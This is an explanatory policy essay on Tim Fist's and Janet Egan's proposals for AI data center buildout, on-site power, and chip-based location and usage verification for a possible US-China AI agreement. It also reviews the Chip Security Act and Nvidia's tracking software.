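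His list of measures included new standards for protecting weights, checks on the chip supply chain, background screening for staff, and help from the intelligence agencies. IFP thought the security requirements in the Biden order were too weak.

Toward the end of the ChinaTalk episode, Schneider raised a problem with the plan. If the United States pulled far ahead and protected its models too well for China to steal them, China would have little reason to leave the data centers alone and might sabotage them with drones or by damaging the cooling systems.

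Fist was more optimistic, at least about theft. He expected companies to use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, so that they could deal with misuse, speed up their own research, and make smaller versions that were cheaper to run for customers. A model used only inside a company gives attackers fewer ways in. He accepted that thieves would probably get it eventually, but thought a delay would let American companies use it to extend their lead and improve their cyber defenses. He admitted that there was "some hand-waving in this theory of victory."

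Fist's answer on sabotage was much less detailed. He agreed that cheap drones were a threat but had no view on what it would cost to stop them. A lead makes sabotage more tempting, so the security half of the bargain is incomplete without an estimate of that cost. Schneider also thought that strict background checks would drive out the Chinese researchers American labs depend on, and the conversation moved on before Fist could respond.

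### Who pays

Datta acknowledged to Frazier that data centers can raise other people's electricity bills. On-site power avoids some of this, but only if it comes from new generation. Opponents of an Amazon deal to take power from an existing nuclear plant argued that it would raise costs for everyone else nearby. Special compute zones on federal land, where local governments have less control, would get around local resistance without addressing the complaints behind it.

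The complaints have since become more common. A Gallup poll in March 2026 found that 71% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). In a Pew survey that summer, 54% said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

Fist himself raised the main financial objection to gas. A gas plant takes up to 20 years to pay for itself, and he told ChinaTalk that gas would probably be obsolete within about ten years. AI chips last only four to six years, so the data center's owner will have several chances to switch to cheaper power and leave the plant without a customer. The plant's owner could then connect it to the grid, but might find no buyers at a profitable price.

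AI companies can afford on-site power. In June 2026, S&P Global put its cost at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice what large customers typically pay for grid power. In the cost calculation above, raising the power price from $80 to $165 adds about 10% to a data center's yearly cost, which is reasonable for opening months earlier. The risk falls mostly on whoever owns the plant after the AI company leaves.

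### What had happened by late 2026

The first part of Fist's forecast came true slightly early, at least for site size. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware alone. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. These are estimates, and about one in five is likely to be off by a factor of more than 1.4.

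Fist's forecast was about a cluster that trains one model, though, and a site can do many jobs at once. Epoch AI lists three companies as users of Colossus 2, so it is not clear that anyone has used a full gigawatt for a single training run.

A 5 GW cluster by 2030 is possible but far from certain. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That would be 2.2 times today's record in about a year and a half. If the record kept growing at that pace for another year and a half, it would reach 5 GW in late 2029. A cluster could reach 5 GW sooner by combining several sites.

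IFP's fear that most new AI data centers would have to go abroad looks too pessimistic so far. Most of the facilities Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, even though it includes smaller sites from other countries. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest facilities go from empty land to operation in under two years. Companies built the first gigawatt-scale sites without special compute zones, which suggests the zones were not necessary at that size, though IFP designed them for clusters five times as large.

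Fist was right that companies would turn to on-site power. By May 2026 they had proposed more than 130 GW of it in the United States, where a grid connection can take up to seven years, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). But S&P Global's reporting is closer to Della Rocca's view. It says on-site power should meet only about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030, and that most analysts see it as a stopgap until the grid catches up.

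SpaceXAI is building its own 1.2 GW power plant, according to Morales's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (2026). Musk also said in November that a new grid connection would give Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The utility has not confirmed that figure, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW.

The Trump administration moved in the direction Fist wanted on permits. IFP (2025) formally recommended special compute zones to the administration in March 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan that July called for faster permits, lighter environmental reviews and secure federal zones for sensitive work, according to Forrester's *America’s AI Action Plan*. Forrester expected the changes to take a long time and to meet local resistance.

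The largest current proposal is SpaceX's campus of up to 6 GW in Cochise County, Arizona, which would be big enough for Fist's 2030 cluster. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the company cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades and may use gas turbines to cover the gap in supply. The state's attorney general has asked the county to postpone its December 9 vote.

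## Verifying an international agreement through chips: the 2026 interview

In June 2026, Fist and Janet Egan explained to host Tristan Harris on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast how the United States and China could use chips to check that both were complying with an AI agreement.

Fist began by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all recently expressed support for having the option of a global slowdown or pause. They thought they were close to recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that can design and build its own successor. He said they worried that people would misuse much more capable models and that humans would lose control of systems they no longer understood. A slowdown would give safety research and public institutions time to catch up.

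Supporting the option commits a company to very little. Harris pointed out that a lab slowing down alone just gives up its lead, and that any lab or country could promise to stop and then continue in secret. A slowdown therefore needs some way to catch cheating.

Fist thought the same technology could support a narrower agreement. Both governments feared that criminals or terrorists would get hold of models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. The technology would probably help less than he suggested, because a stolen model can run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it, and a small number of chips is easy to hide.

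### Why chips

Egan said verification would start with compute because data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. Fist added that Nvidia, TSMC and the large US cloud companies dominate the supply, so a few companies could change the design of most new chips or report where they are.

Fist's shares for those three stages (90%, 90% and 70%) multiply to about 57%, which leaves some 8.6 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips outside the supply chain he described. These include Google's own chips, which should be easy to add, and Huawei's, which are harder because Nvidia can't put a feature in them. China would have to build its own version and let other countries test it.

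### Where a chip is

Location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a signal to estimate how far away it can be. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China.

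The chip is probably much closer than that, because signals in optical fiber are about a third slower and rarely take a straight route. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

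A slow reply shows much less, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may be delaying the answer. The check also relies on a secret key inside the chip to prove that the right chip replied. A smuggler who extracted the key could use a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai.

### What a chip has been doing

A slowdown agreement would also have to cover how people use the chips. Fist suggested that a data center keep a private log of its chips' work and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the log. Any change to the log would produce a different fingerprint, so if the owner later shows the log to an inspector, the inspector can confirm that nobody has edited it since the fingerprint was published. Nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the log, so rivals learn no trade secrets.

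The fingerprint can't show that the log was true in the first place. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a chip, can help by producing a signed record of what the chip ran. Egan said that Intel, AMD and Nvidia already ship something like it for security, but that using it to prove claims about AI development is still at an early stage.

For now, verification through chips works only for owners who want to prove something. A lab could show that a thousand chips ran an approved model last week, but it could not use the same method to show that it trained nothing on other chips, which a slowdown agreement would require. For that, inspectors would need a complete list of chips and an account of how each one was used over time.

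Egan said researchers have begun to tell training from inference by looking at signals such as a chip's energy use and running time, without seeing the data. This may not be enough, because a data center that only runs inference could be producing training data for the next model. Egan also said other groups are designing monitoring devices to install next to the chips in existing data centers.

### Tampering and time

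Fist said that existing features could support a verification regime now, but it would be "extremely brittle" and easy to break for anyone willing to tamper with the chips. Egan thought that making the devices tamper-proof against a sophisticated government was well over a year away. Untracked compute may also become harder to find. Egan said that large data centers are easy to spot from space mainly because their owners have had little reason to hide them, and that some owners may start building underground.

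Better chips would take longer still. A manufacturer has to finalize a design about a year before production starts, and Fist thought it would take at least another year for the new chip to make up most of the world's compute. Even if the design were finished in June 2026, that would mean mid-2028 at the earliest, and nearly half the world's compute could still be on older chips. Many people at the leading labs told him they expected recursive self-improvement before then, within 18 months or by the end of 2027.

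He therefore wanted to combine existing chip features with human inspectors, who would make about 10,000 random checks a year. He thought this could work within 12 months. He also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic set up a data center and practice verifying each other's claims. This would be a cheap way to find out which methods work, though neither company would attack the system as hard as a government might.

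Fist said that fewer than 50 people were working on the engineering side of this work, and that he had probably met nearly all of them. He thought many thousands of people elsewhere had the right skills, such as testing whether an attacker can extract a chip's secret key.

### The nuclear comparison

Fist and Egan relied heavily on nuclear arms control to argue that verification is possible. Fist gave the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles that could reach their targets in under ten minutes. An American machine called CargoScan X-rayed rail cars leaving a Soviet missile factory. It showed a missile's diameter, which was enough to identify a banned type, without revealing the rest of the design.

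Fist said the two countries had developed CargoScan together, but the show later issued a correction saying the United States had developed it alone. The story is therefore weaker evidence that rivals can build such tools together, though the Soviet Union did allow an American machine at its own factory. Fist also said the technology made the treaty possible, but the countries signed the treaty in 1987 and CargoScan only began operating in 1990. That is somewhat encouraging for AI, because it suggests that governments can agree on inspections before the tools are ready.

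Fist's other example was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has about 300 monitoring stations that can detect underground explosions. He said no country that signed it has tested a weapon since. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested after the treaty opened for signature in 1996, but none of them had signed. Despite this monitoring, the treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

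Egan added that a RAND physicist and others had doubted that seismic sensors could tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, which slowed progress toward a ban. Seismic stations have since detected all six North Korean tests. This is a fair reason not to give up early, but seismic sensors can detect an explosion without the country's cooperation, whereas a chip reports on itself only if its owner leaves the reporting system intact.

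Chips are also harder to classify than missiles. A missile of the wrong diameter is itself a violation, but the same chip can run a chatbot one day and train a banned model the next. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI made a related point in *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024). He thought the nuclear comparison was useful because both supply chains are concentrated. But he said uranium has only two main uses, while people use chips in phones and game consoles, so limits on compute intrude much more on ordinary life.

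Egan's example of Iraq is probably the most relevant precedent. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret nuclear weapons program that was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had missed it because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Egan told this story to show that an imperfect system can improve, but it also shows that the first version can miss what it was meant to find. With a slowdown meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, there might be no chance to correct such a failure.

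### Conditional export controls

Fist's most practical proposal was what he called conditional export controls. Current rules restrict chips mostly by performance. Under his version, Washington would still block chips above a certain performance by default, but would allow exports to more countries if the chips had features that reduced the risk of diversion, such as location verification. He said the government could do this with its existing powers. Egan agreed that location checks would make enforcement cheaper and let officials approve more sales.

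This gives chip companies a reason to build the features, and Fist called it a "release valve" for an industry that wants to export as much as possible. But the reward only motivates companies if the default export rules are strict. When BIS licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for China in 2026, it gave up much of its leverage to get better hardware. It regained some in November, when it imposed license requirements on Malaysia, Singapore and other countries.

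Like inspections, location checks can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not who is renting it.

Fist also wanted the government to understand AI better before it had to decide on any of this. He said only one US office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for tracking what the most advanced models can do and telling the rest of government. It had about 30 staff and a budget of about $15 million, not much more than the $11.8 million a year that he and Grunewald had estimated for chip inspections alone. He called expanding the center a "no regrets move", which seems right, since the government would need this knowledge whether or not it signed an agreement.

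### The Chip Security Act

The bill closest to Fist's proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. It would require location verification for advanced chips before export. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, it would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

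The bill requires less tracking than the name suggests. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including internet pings, on-site audits, and certification by US companies that keep control of their chips. Audits would resemble the inspections Fist proposed in 2023, while certification would rely mostly on a company's own statement that it still controls its chips.

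The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. In July, senators planned to add the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

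It was still not law in early December. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

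### Nvidia's objections and its tracking software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays both statements from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so Foster's account is the only evidence of the private remark.

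Nvidia's own product supports him. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Wccftech. TechInformed reports that the software estimates location partly from how long a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. So "infeasible" was wrong, at least for cooperative customers, and "untested" is fairer because nobody has shown that the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

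On November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive faced questions in Congress, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for non-US cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. It also said it trusted Congress to decide which chips, and how many, could go to "countries of concern". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg's reporters saw this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

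The requirement is a small step so far toward what Fist and Egan wanted. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the 20 million chips in Fist's count, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The requirement also doesn't apply to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

### Surveillance and Chinese distrust

Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's products contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and Nvidia has denied it, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. A location check measures how quickly a chip answers, so it needs none of these and gives nobody the power to shut the chip down. Still, a Chinese buyer may reasonably dislike a chip that reports to an American company.

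Fist responded to fears of surveillance by saying that verification would cover huge data centers at a relatively small number of sites, not people's personal devices. This largely addresses O'Keefe's concern about ordinary users, provided governments keep to that limit. It does little to reassure the Chinese government, because an agreement would monitor its most important data centers.

Egan's better answer to that was to involve independent experts from other countries. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China held up Australian lobsters at its ports, citing traces of metals. Australia tested the lobsters and said they were safe, but this changed nothing because it was one government's word against another's. Chinese officials would have just as little reason to trust a chip record that only Nvidia could vouch for.

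The Chip Security Act could make this harder. It would use location verification to keep chips away from China, while an agreement would need China to accept the same technology as a neutral tool. Beijing already opposes the bill. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington accused the United States of "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

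### The US-China talks

In June, Egan had seen a "policy window" opening, because President Trump had said after a summit with Xi Jinping that working together on AI safeguards was possible. The two leaders met again in September. Senate Democrats used the meeting to put pressure on Trump during a debate over export controls, which Roll Call described in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The United States then announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

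Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this was not in any written statement from the talks.

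Chip verification would do little to check that last promise. A signed record can show that a model ran, but not whether an officer considered its advice before acting on it. The technology is much better suited to checking a limit on training, which neither side mentioned in its account of the talks.
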